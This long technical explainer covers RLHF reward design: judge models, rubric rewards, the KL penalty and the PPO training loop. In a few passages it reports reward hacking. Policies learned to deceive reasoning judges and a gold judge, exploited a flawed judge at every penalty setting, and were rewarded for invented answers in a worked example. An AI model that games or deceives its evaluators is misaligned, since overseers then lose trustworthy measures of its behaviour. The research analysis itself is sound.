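With direct scoring, the judge runs during training instead of during labelling, and this can take a lot of computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with judges that reasoned before scoring. Each full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge. Eight replies to a prompt need eight scores but form 28 pairs, and the team found that training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long.

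### Rubrics

A score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what counts as good. A rubric spells it out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 requirements for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. If c_j is 1 when the reply meets requirement j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that requirement's weight, the reward is

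r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

They gave essential requirements a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counted for 0.9.

If a patient asks about using ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a rubric might require a warning about bleeding (essential), advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist (important), the name of a safer painkiller (optional) and no suggestion to stop the blood thinner (pitfall). A reply that misses only the painkiller scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90, and one that misses only the bleeding warning scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. The simplest rubric reward, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, is the fraction of requirements met, so both replies would score 0.75. A verifiable reward is a rubric reward with a single requirement that a program can check.

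The team also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This worked better than the fixed weights, although it makes the reward harder to inspect. The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
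| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over plain scoring came from the reference answer, since a judge with that answer and no rubric reached 31.7%. HealthBench also favours rubrics somewhat, because it grades replies with rubrics and the same model, GPT-4o mini, served as judge in training and testing. But Gunjal and colleagues also found a relative gain of up to 7% over plain scoring on a multiple-choice science test, where the style of grading matters much less. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and helped small judges most. A single list of generic requirements for all prompts did poorly.

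*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists typical faults in machine-written rubrics: missing requirements, requirements that mix several qualities, requirements that reward the worse reply, and near-duplicates, which make a sum count the same quality twice. It proposes splitting broad requirements, deleting faulty ones and giving overlapping ones less weight. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates overall quality from the pattern of passes and failures, much as an exam board might do with questions of differing difficulty.

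Checking each requirement separately also multiplies the work. With 16 replies to a prompt and ten requirements, the judge has to give 160 verdicts. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), with 50 training steps on about 320 prompts, the judging cost roughly $12. For larger runs, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that needs less computation. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. A policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge, which took 10.7 times as long to do the judging.

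### Judges that reason before scoring

Since 2025, several groups have trained judges to write an analysis before giving a verdict. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes two early examples. DeepSeek-GRM writes critiques and its own evaluation rules, and Reward Reasoning Models reason more about harder inputs. Developers with trusted labels can train such a judge by reinforcement learning, because a program can check the judge's verdicts against the labels. Liu and colleagues gave their judges a reward that fell with the square of the scoring error. On their scale from 0 to 9, an exact match earned 1 and an error of three points earned 0.89.

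A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and supplied their trusted labels. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning at different lengths. Agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. They still used a probability-weighted mean of the final score as the reward for the policy.

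A 14-billion-parameter judge trained to score without reasoning reached an agreement of 87.8, which is nearly as good. Yet policies trained with the non-reasoning judges scored high with those judges but low with the gold judge. Adding rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent this failure. Policies trained with the long-reasoning judges scored high with both those judges and the gold judge, because they learned to write replies that deceived both.

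A judge that reasons before answering doesn't always give a better training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies by Elo rating, based on head-to-head contests decided by a gold judge. Policies trained with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 961 when the judge answered directly and at 803 when it reasoned first. In a separate experiment, the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test did not train the best policy. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that human raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate of two reward models. Test accuracy is useful for rejecting poor judges, but the only sure way to choose between good ones is to train a policy with each.

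### What developers use now

Anthropic still uses AI feedback based on written principles, though the principles have changed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It gives reasons for its principles, whereas the company's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it turns those rankings into a reward.

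A model can also judge replies from an earlier or current version of itself. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model as the starting policy and as the judge, which stayed frozen while the policy changed. Human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

For R1, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on preference labels, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number. Programs still check tasks with checkable answers. For the rest, the developers prepare training data with rubrics, and the policy itself acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge and write at the same time, with what DeepSeek calls a minimal set of human annotations. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust because the judge can draw on the model's full reasoning ability. The judge also improves along with the policy, so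 it can't fall behind as a frozen reward model does. But the standard can shift during training, and a model that misunderstands a subject may make the same mistake when writing a reply and when grading it.

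## What does the KL penalty do to the trained model?

A policy trained only on a score moves towards whatever scores highest, including replies that the scorer misjudges. The KL penalty makes this movement costly. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, moving the policy 3 nats further from the reference model is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.3. Multiplying beta and all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the starting model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used a beta of 0.1 for summaries of news articles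 and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

The objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that Jaques and colleagues applied to melodies and molecules in 2016. They divided the reward by a constant c and subtracted the KL divergence, which amounts to the same objective with c as beta. In one experiment, they took a network trained on 30,000 songs and rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key. When they trained it on these rewards alone, the original network assigned the notes in the new melodies a typical probability of only 0.026. That is about 1 in 38, and there were 38 possible actions at each step, so the melodies were nearly random as measured by the original network. Versions whose training also took the original network into account kept a higher probability, even after 3 million training steps.

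### The ideal policy

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Putting this into the objective for any policy π, the reference model cancels out:

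expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula without deriving it, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) supplied this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers and points out that a reply the reference model never gives stays at probability 0, whatever its reward.

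Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt also changes the normalizing constant Z, which cancels the effect. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore does not affect the result.

Real training only approaches the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest possible reward at each level of KL divergence and found that their policies were still well short of it after two million continuations, though more training closed most of the gap.

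### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a user asks when a small museum closes, and there are only three possible replies. A vague reply has a reference probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0. A suggestion to check the museum's website has a probability of 0.25 and a reward of 1. A confident reply with an exact time has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 3.

With a beta of 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

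| Beta | Vague | Website | Exact time | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 2.74 |

The row for a beta of 1 shows why the policy settles where it does. The exact time has a reward of 3 and a penalty of log(0.42/0.05) ≈ 2.13, which leaves 0.87. The vague reply has a reward of 0, but the policy now gives it less often than the reference model does, so its penalty is −0.87, and subtracting that also leaves 0.87. The website reply comes to 0.87 too. Since every reply has the same value after the penalty, the policy gains nothing by shifting probability between them.

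Suppose the exact time is invented. The reward model still gives that reply a 3, but the true values of the three replies are 0, 1 and 0, so the policy's average true value equals the probability of the website reply. It rises from 0.25 to 0.31 at a beta of 2, then falls to 0.29 at a beta of 1 and 0.08 at a beta of 0.5. The average reward rises with each reduction in beta, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

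The probability of the good reply, the one about the website, rises and then falls because, as beta shrinks, a reply gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average. That average passes 1, the website reply's reward, at a beta of about 1.5. Below that, the reply with the invented time gains probability while both the website reply and the vague reply lose it.

The best beta therefore depends on where the reward is wrong and by how much, which the developer usually doesn't know. Even at the best setting, the true value reaches only 0.31. The penalty slows good changes as well as bad ones. If the exact time had been correct, a beta of 2 would have held the best reply to 17%. In practice there may be no setting that helps. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a flawed judge with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and all of the policies exploited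 the judge.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a measure of how well the possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. In the museum example, the prior odds of the exact time against the vague reply are 1 to 14. With a beta of 1, the evidence multiplies them by about 20, so the posterior odds are 20 to 14.

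When a reward model is trained on preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, e raised to the gap between two replies' scores gives the odds that the judge prefers the first to the second. With a beta of 1, the ideal policy's odds of producing the first reply rather than the second are therefore the reference model's odds times the judge's odds. A beta of 0.5 squares the judge's odds, as if a second, independent judge had supplied the same evidence.

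The interpretation also explains why training needs a penalty even if the reward is perfect. Without one, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several replies if they tie. A model asked for a bedtime story would tell the same one every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking, because it doesn't depend on an error in the reward. With the penalty, the target is a distribution of replies, including less likely ones.

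They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Their evidence is that maximising reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without maximising a reward work well. The dispute is partly about names, since the usual algorithm is the same under either description. More practically, choosing a target distribution is a separate decision from choosing how to reach it. A developer can approximate the same target without training by sampling many replies from the reference model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues used this method to estimate the best possible reward.

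Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help with choosing beta. It also treats every score as equally reliable evidence, because the same beta applies to all replies. A careful statistician would give less weight to the score of a reply unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### Rewards that only pass or fail

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by the same factor, e^(1/β). If the reference model passes a check 10% of the time, the ideal policy passes 45% of the time with a beta of 0.5 and 94% with a beta of 0.2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as beta approaches 0, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with the rejected replies filtered out. The accepted replies keep their relative frequencies. With no penalty, a policy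 that always repeats one accepted reply scores as well as this filtered model.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that accepted errors also keep their relative frequencies. Suppose a faulty check accepts one right answer and one wrong answer, and the reference model gives the right one twice as often. The ideal policy does the same at every value of beta, so a third of its accepted answers are wrong.

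Both results describe the ideal policy. Dymetman argues that a network usually can't match it exactly, and that when beta is small, the objective ranks the policies the network can represent almost entirely by their pass rates. In an example with five replies, one policy passes 93% of the time and almost preserves the reference model's mix of accepted replies. Another passes 98% of the time but gives a single reply 88% of the probability. The second policy scores higher on the objective when beta is below about 0.06. Lowering beta can therefore make a network's replies much less varied than the formula suggests.

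Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems without a KL penalty, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers at the start. After training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same one, the share averaged 16.0%, though it varied widely between runs. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely.

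### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for using the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid, and in their style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic.

Entropy, written H, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different replies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the connection as an identity:

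−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y)

The first term, entropy, rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is probable under the reference model. In one of their three methods, Jaques and colleagues added the original network's log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy term. The best policy for that objective is deterministic, so it always chooses the same next note after a given opening.

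Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies on the sentiment classifier's score without a KL penalty, and gave one of them an entropy bonus. The policy without the bonus produced the same string after every story excerpt shown in the paper, containing "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The policy with the bonus varied its output slightly but still wrote gibberish, with fragments such as "prisingly" stuck to the ends of other words. The classifier gave both policies' texts an average log odds of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Encouraging variety didn't make the text readable, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense.

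These samples also show how a reward can fail outside its valid range, since they were nothing like the product reviews the classifier had learned from. Jaques and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a network to design drug-like molecules. It could earn a high score by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for very short sequences and long runs of carbon.

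A KL penalty deters many such tricks at once because the reference model gives nonsense a tiny probability, but it is a weak defence against plausible mistakes. Suppose a happy, sensible continuation has a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰ and a classifier score of 3, and a string of gibberish has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ and a score of 8. The gibberish becomes as likely as the sensible text only if 5/β makes up for a difference of 150 nats, which requires a β of about 0.03. A fluent but dishonest reply with a score of 8 and a probability of e⁻⁵² has only 2 nats to make up, so it becomes more likely than the sensible text at any β below 2.5.

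In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to make continuations follow from the story. The instructions asked labellers to choose the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation and didn't mention whether it fit the story.

### Training with and without the penalty

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, measured the KL penalty's effect on film reviews. They first trained GPT-2 on positive reviews, then used PPO to raise a sentiment classifier's score for its continuations. In the runs with a penalty, they adjusted beta during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.1. The figures in the table are averages over five runs, and the last column counts the word pairs that occur only once in all the generated text.

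| Policy | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.539 | 35.5 | 51,151 |
| PPO with the penalty | 0.626 | 35.0 | 50,522 |
| PPO without the penalty | 0.796 | 42.9 | 37,040 |

The policy trained with the KL penalty gained about a third as much in sentiment as the one trained without it, but lost almost no fluency or variety. Without the penalty, perplexity rose by a fifth and the number of unique word pairs fell by more than a quarter.

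The team also asked people to rate texts from policies that started from GPT-2 without the extra training on reviews. The average rating for coherence was 3.46 with the penalty and 3.16 without it, compared with 4.13 for human-written continuations. The average rating for positive sentiment was 3.58 with the penalty and 4.36 without it. The difference in coherence with and without the penalty was statistically significant, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another, so its size is uncertain.

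The failure was also milder than the gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that the unpenalised policy learned to produce stock praise whatever the context. Given the opening of a serious review of an Ingmar Bergman war film, it wrote "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and then repeated the recommendation. This kind of collapse may not show up in perplexity, because each stock phrase is ordinary English. The penalty didn't completely remove this behaviour, since the penalised policy continued the same review with advice to buy the DVD.

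*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the diversity of a model's output keeps falling during training without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. This trade-off is worthwhile if the starting model is already capable, but a penalty on a weak model can hold back learning. A small penalty may only delay a collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty about its answers, a penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.005 slowed the growth in certainty and the loss of entropy, but performance still declined.

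Staying close to the reference model might also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier ability it loses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. These correlations also don't establish that adding a KL penalty would prevent the loss.

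### The sign error

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code produced a model that wrote fluently but behaved badly. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received the highest reward for the text that labellers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the policy close to natural language. They don't explain how the two reversals interacted, but probably the first applied to the whole penalised reward, which would have turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural language, and the second turned it back into a penalty.

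Because the labellers had to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. The text was fluent, and the researchers called it "maximally bad output".

The penalty had worked as intended. It depends only on how probable a text is under the reference model, and a model trained on a large body of human writing gives some probability to almost every kind of fluent text, including obscene text. The penalty can therefore keep a policy's output readable, but the reward alone determines which readable text the policy learns to write. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, just as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

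## How does the PPO training loop work, step by step?

Nobody can compute the ideal policy for a real prompt, so training approaches it in small steps. PPO, the standard algorithm for this in RLHF, repeats a cycle in which the policy generates a batch of replies, three other networks evaluate them, and the trainer adjusts the policy slightly.

### The four networks

| Network | What it computes | Does training change it? |
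|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each next token | Yes |
| Value network | The reward still to come, predicted from an unfinished reply | Yes |
| Reference model | The probability of the same tokens under the starting model | No |
| Reward model | One score for the finished reply | No |

The value network and the reward model are easy to confuse because both output a single number. Partway through the reply, the value network forecasts the reward model's score combined with the KL penalties still to come. According to Lambert, the value network usually starts as a copy of the reward model, a practice that dates from InstructGPT.

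A reward classifier or a judge model can replace the reward model. If a programmed check replaces it instead, only the other three networks are needed. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory for all four networks at close to four times that of the policy alone.

### One iteration

1. The policy writes a reply to each prompt in the batch, and the trainer records the log-probability of every token. Call the policy at this moment π_old.
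2. The reward model scores each finished reply.
3. The reference model reads the same replies and gives its own log-probability for every token. Subtracting it from the policy's gives the token's log-ratio.
4. The trainer combines the score and the log-ratios into a reward for each token.
5. The value network's predictions turn these rewards into advantages, which estimate how much better each token turned out than expected.
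6. The trainer takes a few gradient steps, small changes to the parameters of the policy and the value network. It then discards the batch and returns to step 1.

Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 replies for their style tasks and took four gradient steps on each batch. Training on two million replies therefore took about 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common.

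### From one score to a reward for every token

PPO needs a reward for each token, not only a score for the whole reply. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the usual solution as

r_t = −β · log( π_old(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose a reply has four tokens with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the reward model scores the reply 2.0, and beta is 0.1.

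| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Predicted value before the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.08 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 − 0.03 = 1.97 | 1.6 |

The rewards add up to 1.85, which is the score of 2.0 minus 0.1 times the total log-ratio of 1.5. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. Over many replies, the penalties outweigh such bonuses because the KL divergence is never negative.

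Long replies can incur a large total penalty. With an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token and the same beta, a reply of 1,000 tokens loses 2.0, as much as the whole score in the example. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that the penalty could keep a model from learning to reason at length.

### Advantages

The last column of the table contains invented predictions from the value network. They allow a separate judgement of each token:

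δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

V_t is the predicted value before token t, and the value after the last token is 0. For the third token, δ is −0.08 + 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.42, which is positive because the predicted value rose by more than the token's penalty. The four values of δ are 0.05, −0.19, 0.42 and 0.37.

These figures are only as good as the value network, which starts out inaccurate. The alternative is to ignore its later predictions and credit each token with everything that actually followed, but then a good ending also rewards a bad second token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two, working backwards from the end of the reply:

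A_t = δ_t + λ · A_(t+1)

When λ is 0, the advantage is just δ, and when λ is 1, it is the actual rewards minus the prediction V_t. With a λ of 0.95, the four advantages are 0.57, 0.54, 0.77 and 0.37. The second token's advantage is positive even though its δ was negative, because the positive δs of the later tokens outweigh it. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language model training usually omits this, since the score applies to the whole reply.

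The value network trains on the same data. Its target for each token is its old prediction plus the advantage, and its loss is the squared error between its current prediction and that target. For the first token, training moves the prediction from 1.2 towards 1.77.

### The clipped objective

The policy update maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ), where ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

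- π is the policy as it stands now, partway through the update, and π_old is the policy that wrote the batch.
- ρ_t is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since then. It also corrects for the fact that the replies come from a slightly outdated policy.
- A_t is the advantage, which stays fixed during the update.
- ε sets the size of the permitted change, for example 0.2.
- clip moves a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of it, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

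Suppose the third token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it. Its advantage is positive, so raising its probability raises the objective, but only up to 0.36. Above 0.36, the objective uses the clipped product, which is smaller and constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would raise the objective, but only down to 0.24.

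Taking the minimum matters when an update moves a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the third token's probability fell to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped product would be smaller than the clipped one, so its gradient would still push the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move too far in the desired direction without blocking corrections. It doesn't strictly limit the ratio, because all tokens share the same parameters and a gradient step for one token can move another's ratio outside the clipping range.

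On the first gradient step every ratio should be 1, so clipping has no effect until the second. In practice the ratios can differ slightly from 1 even then, because large systems generate text and train with different software. Lambert explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Several open-source libraries therefore multiply each token's loss by a second correction factor and cap that factor, in one case at 2.

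The permitted change is proportional to the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002 per batch before its gradient disappears. This can slow learning of rare but important reasoning steps. Partly for this reason, the newer algorithm GSPO computes one ratio for the whole reply, and CISPO, also newer, caps the ratio's weight but keeps a gradient for every token.

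### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from π_old in each iteration. Because the trainer replaces π_old at every iteration, clipping doesn't limit the total change over training. For example, a token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by 20% per iteration reaches 38% after 20 iterations.

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed. By the twentieth iteration the token's log-ratio is about 3.6, so with a beta of 0.1 each use of the token lowers the reward by 0.36. But the penalty does little to control a single step because, as Shen and colleagues note, the trainer computes the token rewards once, when the policy generates the replies, and doesn't revise them during the update.

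TRPO, PPO's predecessor, limited each step by constraining the KL divergence from the recent policy, so "KL constraint" can refer to either that limit or the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the two limits conflict. As training proceeds, the recent policy moves away from the initial model, so a policy that must stay near both has less and less room to change. They kept PPO's clipping but split the KL penalty between the initial model and the recent policy. On 1,000 helpfulness prompts, a judge model preferred the new version's replies to ordinary PPO's 60% of the time. The split weakens the pull towards the initial model, which by itself would allow a higher reward. However, their version also earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, so looser regularisation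 doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Adjusting beta to hold a target

A fixed beta doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust beta:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

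new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 8 nats and the measured divergence is 10, the relative error is 0.25. The controller caps it at 0.2 and raises beta by 2%. At 7.2 nats the error is −0.1, and beta falls by 1%. No single update changes beta by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The cap matters most at the start of training, when the divergence is near 0 and the error is close to −1.

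A controller also makes the scale of the rewards matter less. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, the policy drifts further and beta rises to compensate. But a developer still has to choose the target KL, and keeping the policy at that target doesn't ensure good replies. Lambert reports that most current implementations use a fixed beta.

### Estimating KL from samples

The log-ratio of a sampled token is one of three common estimates of the KL divergence, known as k1, k2 and k3. With ℓ for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref):

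- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ² / 2
- k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible replies, the reference model assigns yes and no a probability of 50% each, and the policy assigns yes 90%. The true divergence is 0.37 nats.

| Estimate | If the sample is yes | If the sample is no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

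k1 and k3 are right on average, and k2 is biased. k1 can be negative, which makes it noisy. k3 never is, and it usually varies less when the two models are close. In simulations by Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, k3 was more accurate than k1. k2 did better than k1 with few samples and worse with many.

k3 is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who only wants to monitor drift. Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy.

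### Why it matters where the penalty goes

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, like the rest of the score. GRPO, an algorithm that many reasoning models use, instead adds the k3 estimate of the penalty to the loss and differentiates it. *SeRL* (2025) lists two other algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, that put the k1 estimate in the reward.

Putting the KL estimate in the reward gives a different gradient from putting it in the loss because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own replies. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each reply and how often each reply occurs. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the change in log-ratios, while putting it in the reward captures only the change in how often replies occur. With k1, the effect of the change in log-ratios averages out to exactly zero, so the reward placement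 gives the correct gradient and the loss placement gives only noise.

Two cases with the yes-or-no prompt show how large the errors are. Each figure is the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the log odds of yes. A positive gradient pushes the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate and placement | Reference 50%, policy 90% | Reference 1%, policy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.20 | 1.15 |
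| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | 0.66 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Although k3 is unbiased, its gradient is wrong whether it is used in the reward or in the loss. The biased estimate k2 has the right gradient. In the first case, k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. k3 in the loss always pushes in the right direction, but with the wrong strength. Its push is too strong in the first case. In the second, where the policy favours a reply that is rare under the reference model, the push is less than half as strong as it should be, even though the penalty is most needed for such replies.

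Tang and Munos show that differentiating k3 minimises the divergence with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This changes the ideal policy. In the museum example with a beta of 1, the probability of the invented closing time rises from 42% under the usual penalty to 65% under the swapped divergence, while the probability of the honest suggestion to check the website falls from 29% to 12%.

In a reply with many tokens, an early token affects how far later ones stray from the reference model. A KL loss computed token by token misses this effect, but KL penalties in the reward account for it because each token's advantage includes the penalties that follow it.

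### What the experiments measured

How much this matters in practice depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a very small beta of 0.001. Putting k3 in the loss produced similar rewards to using the correct gradient at each level of divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model purely to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but putting k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

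In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on mathematics problems with programmed checks, using values of beta from 0.05 to 1.

- k1 in the reward trained stably and gave the best results.
- k1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. When it was stable, it performed like training with no penalty.
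- k3 in the reward led to a partial or complete collapse at every beta.
- k3 in the loss was stable but gave worse results than k1 in the reward.

For Qwen with a beta of 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% in relative terms on mathematics, and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain from k1 in the reward was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). The results favour k1 in the reward, but they don't establish that its main benefit is on unfamiliar subjects.

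The comparison is also confounded, because the same beta restrains the policy with different strength under the two methods, and lower values of beta gave better results with both. Some of the gain may therefore come from weaker restraint rather than from a correct gradient.

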